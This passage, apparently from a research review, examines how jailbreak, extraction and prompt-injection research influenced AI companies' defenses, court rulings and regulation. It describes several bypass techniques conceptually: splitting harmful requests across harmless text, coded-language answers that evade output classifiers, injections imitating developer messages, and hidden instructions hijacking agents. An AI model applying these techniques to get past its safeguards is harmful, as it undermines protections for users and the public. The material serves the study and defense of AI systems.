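The paper proposes two kinds of safe harbor, which are promises to protect people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Under the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue. It treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201 and waives any usage terms that would forbid the work. In return, researchers test only the permitted systems, protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company should not be the only judge of good faith.

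With a technical safe harbor, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers who follow the rules, and to restore accounts it suspends by mistake. Researchers need this as well as a promise not to sue, because a company that never sues can still end a project by closing an account. Neither promise would protect a researcher from criminal charges. In some countries, for example, it is illegal to make an image generator produce certain material, even as a test.

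### What companies have changed

OpenAI added academic safety research to its safe harbor after seeing an early draft of the paper, according to a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting the proposals. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The report, written by contributors to the original paper, said companies still did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security.

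OpenAI has programs for outside testers, but it controls who takes part. According to CyberScoop, members of its red-teaming network apply, are vetted and work on tests that OpenAI commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate program for work on safety and misuse. Longpre and colleagues had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programs.

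In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. It also tells them to do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. The rule suits ordinary software bugs, which one demonstration can prove. If Anthropic applied it to jailbreaks, it would conflict with measuring an attack's success rate, which can take hundreds of attempts.

Google has made less visible progress. It had no safe harbor in the 2024 survey, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 it still excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure program.

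In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers who do so promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms and to support the researcher if someone else sues. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance for security research excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask about borderline plans beforehand. It uses common security practice to settle disputes about good faith, which is less one-sided than letting the company decide.

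The AI safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If a shop adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a researcher who attacks the chatbot may still break the model developer's terms. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer in its announcement but does not say that Anthropic or any other major developer has adopted the safe harbor.

### Students, foreign researchers and unaffiliated testers

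A public safe harbor is open to anyone who follows its rules, so it should help testers without an employer or university. But when access to a model is restricted by identity, as with Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Rosalind, a student can use it only if a university or company gets access and includes them, and an unaffiliated tester has no organization to apply through.

Foreign researchers' access also depends on governments. A June 2026 order barred them from using Fable 5, and no company's safe harbor could have overridden it. The legal promises that Longpre and colleagues drafted are written for US law, so researchers elsewhere may face claims that the promises don't cover.

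Identity checks on ordinary accounts would make bans harder to escape. Southen was able to finish his project because he could open new accounts. The Copyright Office's view that opening another account isn't circumvention would have little practical value if a company tied every account to a verified person. Unaffiliated testers would also lose their anonymity, and foreign researchers could be shut out if a company didn't accept their documents.

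Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. The stored conversations could show that a researcher flagged as an attacker was running a planned experiment, but they also give Anthropic a copy of an unpublished attack before the researcher has reported it. A student or foreign researcher whose university restricts where research data can be stored may be unable to use the model.

### Telling a researcher from an attacker

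Developers have a reasonable case for restrictions. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent sends the same request as someone who wants to make one. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using automated systems and human review to enforce the company's usage policy, but neither can determine a customer's intentions from the text alone. If every customer who claimed to be doing research were exempt, attackers would make the same claim.

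The Register of Copyrights had similar reservations about a broad exemption. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing power researchers use on other people's servers, which could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection under their legal safe harbor depends on what researchers do, regardless of who they are. Someone who sells a jailbreak or misuses its output has broken the rules and can't claim protection afterward. This argument works well when the harm is limited or reversible, but it is less convincing for weapons instructions, which nobody can take back. They acknowledge that their proposals need a fuller response to counterarguments and more evidence about the trade-offs.

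Companies could identify researchers by having them register in advance. Suppose a doctoral student plans to send a model 500 requests about explosives in March. Under the procedure that Longpre and colleagues sketch, she would first register her name, university, API key, topic and dates. When the company's monitoring flagged her account, the company would find the form and check that her university was on an agreed list, that her requests matched her plan and that she had not previously published flaws without giving notice. If she passed but the company still had concerns, it could suspend her and tell her supervisor why. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days.

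Universities could also vouch for researchers. A developer would give each university its own API keys, and the university would decide who could use them and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The developer would not have to review every applicant and would find it harder to favor friendly researchers. But a university that is liable for misuse might refuse the riskiest projects, and the developer could still choose only uncritical partners.

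Both arrangements work best for people at recognized institutions. Longpre and colleagues want the list to include major universities outside the United States and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models. An independent tester might register through one of these nonprofits if the nonprofit were willing to take responsibility for someone it doesn't employ. Testers without a sponsor can still attack open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can suspend them, but the results may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

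## How attacks changed deployed defenses

When a company changes its product soon after researchers publish an attack, it may be responding to the paper, or it may have already planned the change. The best evidence of influence is a statement that the company acted because of the paper. A change that closely follows a paper and targets the same behavior is weaker evidence. A company can adopt a university group's test without changing its product. A citation shows only that someone at the company knew of the research.

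### Limits on token biasing

The clearest case is the attack that recovered the width of several OpenAI models. Carlini and colleagues thought of it in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized that it would work on commercial APIs. They told the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to Carlini and colleagues, whose team included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both companies made these changes in response to the attack.

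OpenAI's change also broke a legitimate use of logit bias, which was getting log-probabilities for particular tokens. A user who had relied on this reported the problem in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

Carlini and colleagues suggested removing the underlying weakness by adding a wide nonlinear layer before the final scores, though that would take much more computation. A developer could also pad the final layer with extra dimensions and random noise, so that outsiders would measure the wrong width. Google and OpenAI took the simpler step of limiting requests that combine token biasing with log-probabilities. This made the attack roughly ten times more expensive but did not remove the weakness. Anthropic had nothing to change, because its API had never offered token biasing.

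Log-probabilities also continued to reveal other details, such as the number format a model uses for its scores. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed how to identify this format in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. An API turns a prompt's scores into log-probabilities by shifting them all by the same amount. The team searched for a shift that would turn the returned values back into numbers a given format can represent. Twenty values from one request were enough to show that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise format than GPT-4.

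An API that returns only text can still leak information if it lets users add a bias to the model's token scores. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows that rounding in this addition can reveal the scores' absolute values. With exact arithmetic, an outsider could learn only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Whether a service leaks the absolute values depends on the order in which its software processes the scores.

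### Blocking repeated words

OpenAI responded to the repeated-word attack by rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. It began doing so around the time the extraction paper came out in November 2023. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how the security team at Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products, watched this defense develop. ChatGPT also began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

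Dropbox had published a related attack that summer, which is another possible cause of the filter. But the extraction team had warned OpenAI in August, and the filter covered the single-token repeats their paper emphasized.

The filter did not cover repeated two-token phrases. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood used such phrases to make GPT-3.5 reproduce more than 100 tokens of software documentation, and GPT-4 a long Bible passage that closely matched one modern translation. They reported this to OpenAI on January 24, and by January 29 OpenAI had widened the filter to block these phrases.

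Both versions of the filter blocked particular kinds of prompt but left the memorized text in the model. The later fine-tuning attack did not need repetition to extract training text.

OpenAI tightened its screening of fine-tuning data after Zhan and colleagues disclosed their attack on GPT-4. The timing suggests that their report had some influence, though other groups were reporting similar attacks at about the same time.

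### Borrowed tests and citations

Anthropic probably adopted an academic test in its research on classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much ability a model loses when jailbroken. They gave Claude Opus 4 a public set of difficult science questions, first normally and then under two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other.

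Nikolić and colleagues had measured the "jailbreak tax" in much the same way a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite that paper and the StrongREJECT paper as consistent with the result, but don't say they took the method from either.

Citations are weaker evidence that attacks changed a defense. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) opens by citing published jailbreaks, including the EPFL random search and the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. But the paper also says the work was done to meet commitments in Anthropic's own safety policy, so the company might have built the classifiers without those earlier papers.

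### How the main defenses work

To train a model against attacks, developers add known jailbreaks, paired with refusals, to its safety training data. This can stop role-plays and other prompts that circulate online, but it protects against new attacks only if the model generalizes from the examples. Claude v1.3 did not do this reliably in Wei and colleagues' tests.

Instruction priority is a defense against prompt injection attacks such as the one Greshake and colleagues carried out on Bing Chat. The developer marks whether text comes from the company, the user or an outside source, and trains the model to follow the most trusted source when instructions conflict. The model should then treat a command in a web page only as information, though the training can't guarantee this.

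Classifiers add a defense separate from the model's own training. An input classifier can block a recognizable jailbreak template before the model responds. An output classifier can stop attacks that use unusual prompts, such as GCG suffixes, because the harmful answer is still readable. Sharma and colleagues say output classifiers also help against prompts that contain many examples of compliance.

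### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Permitted chemistry content includes the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content includes ways to acquire restricted ones. A language model without safety training generated requests and answers for each category. Software then translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks. Another program generated new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, so part of the training data came from attack research.

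The output classifier estimates the danger after every token, which lets it stop an answer partway through. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimated probability of harm after t tokens, training minimizes the sum over all t of

−y log pₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ),

plus a term for predicting the next token. The sum is small when the classifier recognizes harmful answers early and gives harmless ones a low probability throughout.

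Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

The team then built a version for chemical weapons that used less compute and tested it with automated attacks. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The strong result against human attackers and the low rate of extra refusals therefore come from different systems. Anthropic acknowledges in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that a bug bounty on the classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

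### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's further tests found two ways around the old design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier sometimes failed to recognize because it didn't have access to the request.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, so they added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic first and sends about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier.

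The final design replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations. If a is the list of activations at a token, the probe's score is w·a + b, where the weights w and the number b are set in training. The model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. The team estimates that, for one open model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about eight billion.

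Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is hard because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Standard training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate for that shared opening, even though it contains nothing harmful. The team averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is its averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening has little effect.

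When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
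|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is less certain. If the final design were as easy to break as the old one, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The designs also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

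The paper contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but this overstates the improvement because the old design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison. These rates count every blocked request, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing this final design. Testers in the bounty program had also found none for the two-classifier version, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

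### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

A defense can do well against published attacks because its designers prepared for those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other organizations.

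Most of the automated attacks used a language model to propose prompts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempts. One version also retrained the attacking model during the attack, and another kept the best prompts and varied them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the scoring system.

| Approach | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
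|---|---|---|
| Adding protective text to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training against attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

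The original papers for most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero. Only 2% of a standard set of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions. Many successful attacks on the trained models imitated messages from the system's developer, a tactic that players also used in the agent challenge.

More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in an online contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios. This comparison favors the people, because only one of them had to succeed for a scenario to count as broken.

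The experiments tested whether a defense could be broken, without limiting how much computing the attacker could use. Attackers also received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service might hide. The percentages are therefore strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but they don't reliably estimate what an ordinary customer would achieve.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defense secure and can only show that a serious attempt failed to break it. They criticize the common practice of testing defenses against a fixed set of old attacks, and name xAI and Meta's Llama team among those who have used it. A company that tests its defense with an academic set of attacks may therefore learn little about how it handles new ones.

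Nasr and colleagues did not test Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic's tests come closer to what they recommend, because paid attackers could adapt to the system over many hours. But Nasr and colleagues also recommend testing with attackers who know how the defense works, and Sharma and colleagues left some details of the classifiers out of their paper for security reasons.

### Filtering known attacks

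*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the CISPA research center, compared 17 jailbreak methods on nine models and then added eight defenses. The most successful attack in the study, the EPFL random search, was also one of the easiest to block. It succeeded on 87% of requests on average, but its success rate fell to zero with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta.

The EPFL attack starts from a handwritten template, so its prompts resemble one another and a classifier can learn to detect them. The same classifier lowered the success rate of TAP, which generates varied prompts in ordinary language, only from 65% to 59%. A filter that flags improbable text cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% but had no effect on TAP's. With all eight defenses running together, TAP still succeeded on 19% of requests.

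A version of Meta's classifier stopped the EPFL attack completely in Chu and colleagues' study but failed more than 90% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. The two teams studied different tasks, but much of the gap is probably because Nasr and colleagues used the classifier's responses to improve each attempt, while Chu and colleagues ran existing attacks without redesigning them to get past it.

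Chu and colleagues did not count how many harmless requests the filters blocked, so their results give little indication of how much the filters would disrupt ordinary use. The success rates also reflect more than the effect of the jailbreaks, because the models answered 42% of the supposedly forbidden questions without any jailbreak.

A filter that recognizes a template or a repeated phrase blocks particular prompts, and an attacker may get past it just by rewording them. An output classifier covers more attacks because it examines the answer, which every jailbreak has to produce in some form. But the model can still write that answer, so the attacker has to disguise it from the classifier, as Anthropic's testers did with coded language.

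## How courts, standards bodies and regulators used the results

Companies rarely explain why they changed a product, but judges and government agencies usually publish their reasons, so the influence of attack research on courts and agencies is easier to trace. A judge may still cite a paper for background and decide the case on other grounds. A decision that depends on a paper's finding is better evidence of influence, as is an agency running a university's test itself.

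### Why reproduced text matters in copyright cases

Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts or ideas it conveys. A model that learned only general patterns from a novel may contain nothing the novelist owns. But if a model can reproduce a chapter, the novelist can argue that the model itself contains a copy, and that the company makes another each time it sends the chapter to a user.

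In the United States, reproduction also affects the fair use defense, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much they copied and whether the copying hurts sales or licensing of the original (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). A chatbot that supplied whole articles would weaken the defense because it would serve much the same purpose as the newspaper that published them and might replace it.

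### The Munich ruling

GEMA, which manages music rights for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of them. The court wrote in its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), that computer science research has established that training data "can be contained in models" and extracted as outputs. It cited three papers as support. One was the 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, which extracted about 600 passages from GPT-2. Another was by the law professor James Grimmelmann and A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT and book extraction studies.

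The papers established that memorization was possible, but the judges based their finding about these nine songs on a simpler test. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked the chatbot for the words of each song, its chorus and its verses, and it returned recognizable versions. The judges compared these with the originals and, again citing Cooper and Grimmelmann, ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

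OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output. To show this, it gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The judges replied that GEMA's few plain questions were very different from these puzzles.

Under the judges' reasoning, a copy inside the model can count as a reproduction even if retrieving it is difficult or takes special knowledge, so a jailbreak could help to prove that the copy exists. The judges held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple, but they accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output. An elaborate academic attack might therefore prove that a model contains a text without making the company liable for what the attacker extracted.

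The judges compared memorization to an MP3 file, which stores a song in altered form but is still a copy. They also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing training data, but not copies that remain in the model.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the ruling, argues that models don't have room to store their training data. It cites an estimate of 3.6 bits of memorized information per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, which is far less than the model's training data. This is a good argument against the idea that a model stores everything, but it doesn't rule out storing particular works, since 450 megabytes could hold more than 200,000 lyrics of 2,000 characters each. The post's request for repeatable extraction is more persuasive, though GEMA did submit further outputs for all nine songs.

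OpenAI has appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that can simply be retrieved (Deutschlandfunk, *Rechtsstreit*, 2026). The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending. Unlike the Munich court, a British court had found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store protected works (Norton Rose Fulbright, *A landmark decision in Munich*).

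In July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union publication, the court heard some of the academic research on extracting training data and again treated memorization as copying.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and filed examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles. OpenAI replied in 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used prompts containing parts of the articles.

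As with the extracted books, that complaint doesn't explain where the rest of the text came from. It is a stronger objection when the examples are used as evidence of ordinary use, since few readers would try thousands of prompts to get an old article.

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein cited the "numerous examples" of allegedly infringing outputs when he refused to dismiss several claims, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported. He wrote that these examples, together with publicity about infringement by users, supported "a plausible inference of copyright infringement by third parties". At that stage, the publishers had to show only that their claim was plausible.

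Both sides then tested the models on a scale no university group could afford. The table gives the results as OpenAI described them in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its September request for a ruling without a trial.

| Test | Size | Text reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim instances |
| OpenAI's expert asked about random articles | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | None |
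| OpenAI's expert used adversarial prompts | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for three groups of publishers tried to force reproduction | Over 250 million prompts, some to models not open to the public | Parts of under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The first result, 24 in 20 million, is a rate of 0.00012%. It provides evidence about ordinary use, which the academic extraction studies lacked. At that rate, a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200 instances. The rate reflects OpenAI's safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how much the models have memorized. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million outputs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

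The percentages in the last row are small but could still represent many works. The publishers in the combined cases assert rights in 10.8 million works, and 2.6% of just one million would be 26,000. The figures are also one party's account of the evidence, and PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* notes that the public versions of both sides' filings are heavily redacted.

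The US government filed a statement supporting OpenAI on fair use on September 1, 2026. Judge Stein had not ruled by November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Other US rulings

In two rulings from June 2025, developers benefited from a lack of evidence about outputs. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. He assumed that the model had retained compressed copies, but the authors who sued had not claimed that any infringing text reached users. He wrote that they "would have a different case" if it had.

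Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by thirteen authors. They had argued that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract training text produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. This result helped Meta, but it applies only to those authors' books, and Llama 3.1 70B is known to have memorized large parts of some others.

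Music publishers have used reproduced lyrics in their lawsuit against Anthropic. In October 2025, Judge Eumi Lee let them pursue claims that the company was responsible for its users' infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Must Face Claims Over Users’ Song-Lyric Infringement* (2025). She had dismissed an earlier version in March. The parties argued over fair use on October 21, 2026, without a ruling. At a hearing on October 30, Lee complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Atkins's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (2026).

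A company can also lose a copyright case without showing anyone protected text. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a search tool. ROSS never displayed the summaries to its users, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, but the court found that ROSS had built a rival product and harmed the market for licensing the summaries. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases against chatbot developers.

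### The Copyright Office's report on training

The US Copyright Office relied on memorization research in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on AI training released in pre-publication form in May 2025. Drawing on work such as Cooper and Grimmelmann's, the Office concluded that a model's weights may count as a copy if the model has retained a substantial amount of protected expression. Anyone who then copied or distributed the weights could infringe copyright, even if no user ever asked for the text.

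The Office also thought that copying whole works for training would be easier to justify if the developer effectively prevented the model from reproducing them. Extraction studies can test whether these safeguards work. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, recovered most of a *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro despite a filter against reciting protected text. Courts don't have to follow the Office's advisory report, and the Office took no position on whether any particular company had broken the law.

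### NIST's taxonomy and the AgentDojo tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to attacks and defenses, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The 2025 edition divides attacks on generative models into supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. It uses Wei and colleagues' terms "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization" for handwritten jailbreaks. It covers automated searches such as GCG separately.

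Some of the researchers behind the attacks helped write the guide. Alina Oprea, of Northeastern University, worked on the GPT-2 extraction study that the Munich court cited. Xander Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, worked on the fine-tuning attacks that hide information across harmless-looking examples. The guide gives companies and agencies a common vocabulary, but it is voluntary, so its citations of the attacks don't show that anyone changed a defense.

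AgentDojo is a clearer case of official use. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built it at ETH Zurich in 2024 to test whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. The agent does ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel service, where some of the emails or other data it reads contain an attacker's instructions. The software checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

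In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, described using AgentDojo to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks, developed with testers from the British institute, raised that to 81%. Trying attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The agency added its own scenarios, including one in which the attacker makes the agent run malicious code.

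The agency depended on university software, but its results showed that the risk was much higher than the attacks supplied with the software indicated. Nasr and colleagues later criticized defenses tested only against old attacks for the same reason.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI tests, has released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. It measures a "resilience gap", which is a model's normal safety score minus its score under a standard set of attacks. The same automated judge scores both. Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*.

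The gap alone can mislead buyers. A model that falls from 60% to 50% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 75%, but it is less safe under both conditions. The announcement also says that all the models were "successfully compromised", although four of the 39 did not receive a lower safety grade.

MLCommons designed its benchmark to produce records that companies can use in audits under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The benchmark's attacks include role-playing and encoding, both familiar from academic papers, but the announcement doesn't credit any particular study. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026.

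### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026.

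The Act doesn't specify which attacks to try, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Its copyright chapter calls for technical measures to stop models from reproducing protected training text.

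Signatories to the safety chapter also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. After release, they must give some outside researchers free access. Companies may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. This comes close to the safe harbor Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the company still chooses which researchers to admit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

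The Act does not identify a paper as the reason for its testing duties. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a few months after the first suffix attacks, but companies were using adversarial testing before those attacks. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The link to research is clearer in the code's reference to fine-tuning attacks, because university groups had done much to demonstrate that risk.

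The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by more than 100 experts, uses attack studies to judge whether safeguards work. It concludes that some attacks have become harder but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments could cite it in support of very different rules. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also led one of the groups that drafted the EU code, so attack research could influence the code without being cited in it.

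### Whether incidents mattered more than papers

The fastest and most expensive outcomes had little to do with academic papers. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a private report from Amazon. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' remaining claims in Bartz, but those claims concerned books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement doesn't cover Claude's output, according to The Rio Times. Even in Munich, GEMA's lawyers obtained the decisive evidence by typing simple questions.

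Papers had more influence where officials needed an explanation or a test. The Munich judges used them to explain how a set of numbers could contain a song, and the US agency would have had to build its own test if AgentDojo had not been available. This influence is slower, and it is harder to measure because nobody can know how a court would have ruled without the research.

The Amazon report is also hard to classify as either research or an incident. It describes testing a safeguard by rewording requests, much as university groups do, but few of those groups could have taken the result straight to the White House.

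## Whether attack research is a lasting advantage of universities

Few universities can afford to train a model that competes with Claude or GPT, but many can afford to attack one. The argument that this gives them a lasting advantage has four premises:

1. Entry is cheap, since an account and a few hundred dollars are enough for many experiments.
2. The target is the product people use, so the results matter outside the laboratory.
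3. Outsiders can study every provider and publish results that a provider would rather keep quiet.
4. Computer security already has methods for this work, and they carry over to language models.

Even if all four are true, they show only that universities can do this research well. The advantage lasts only if rivals can't do it equally well, and low costs make the research easier for rivals too. The argument works better as a claim about comparative advantage, which depends on what else a group could do with its money. A university may be worse than Anthropic at attacking models and still achieve more by attacking them than by training a small model of its own.

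### How well the premises hold

The cost of an attack depends on the target, as the gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's audit showed. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Attacking a poorly defended model therefore requires little that only a university has, while the best-defended models may be too expensive for a small group to attack.

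The premise about real products is stronger. *Ares* (2022) criticized most academic attack research for imagining attackers that practitioners did not find convincing, and cited a survey in which organizations considered the subject "futuristic". That objection does not apply to an attack on ChatGPT, which is already in use. But developers now reserve some of their most capable models for approved organizations, so a university may be unable to test them.

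Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, compare academics to independent hackers who look for flaws in good faith. They argue that model providers have to balance safety against usefulness and that safety startups may profit from their own defenses, whereas academia "faces no such constraints". This overstates academics' independence, because they often depend on a company's cooperation. Carlini and colleagues, for example, withheld two of their width measurements at OpenAI's request.

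Some security methods carry over. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that security engineers already deal with huge, opaque programs and intermittent bugs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treated attacks both as a security test and as a measure of progress in machine learning. Other parts of the older research apply less well to jailbreaks. An attack on an image classifier might be limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and it succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Jailbreaks have no such limit and no agreed definition of success.

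### Who wrote the leading papers

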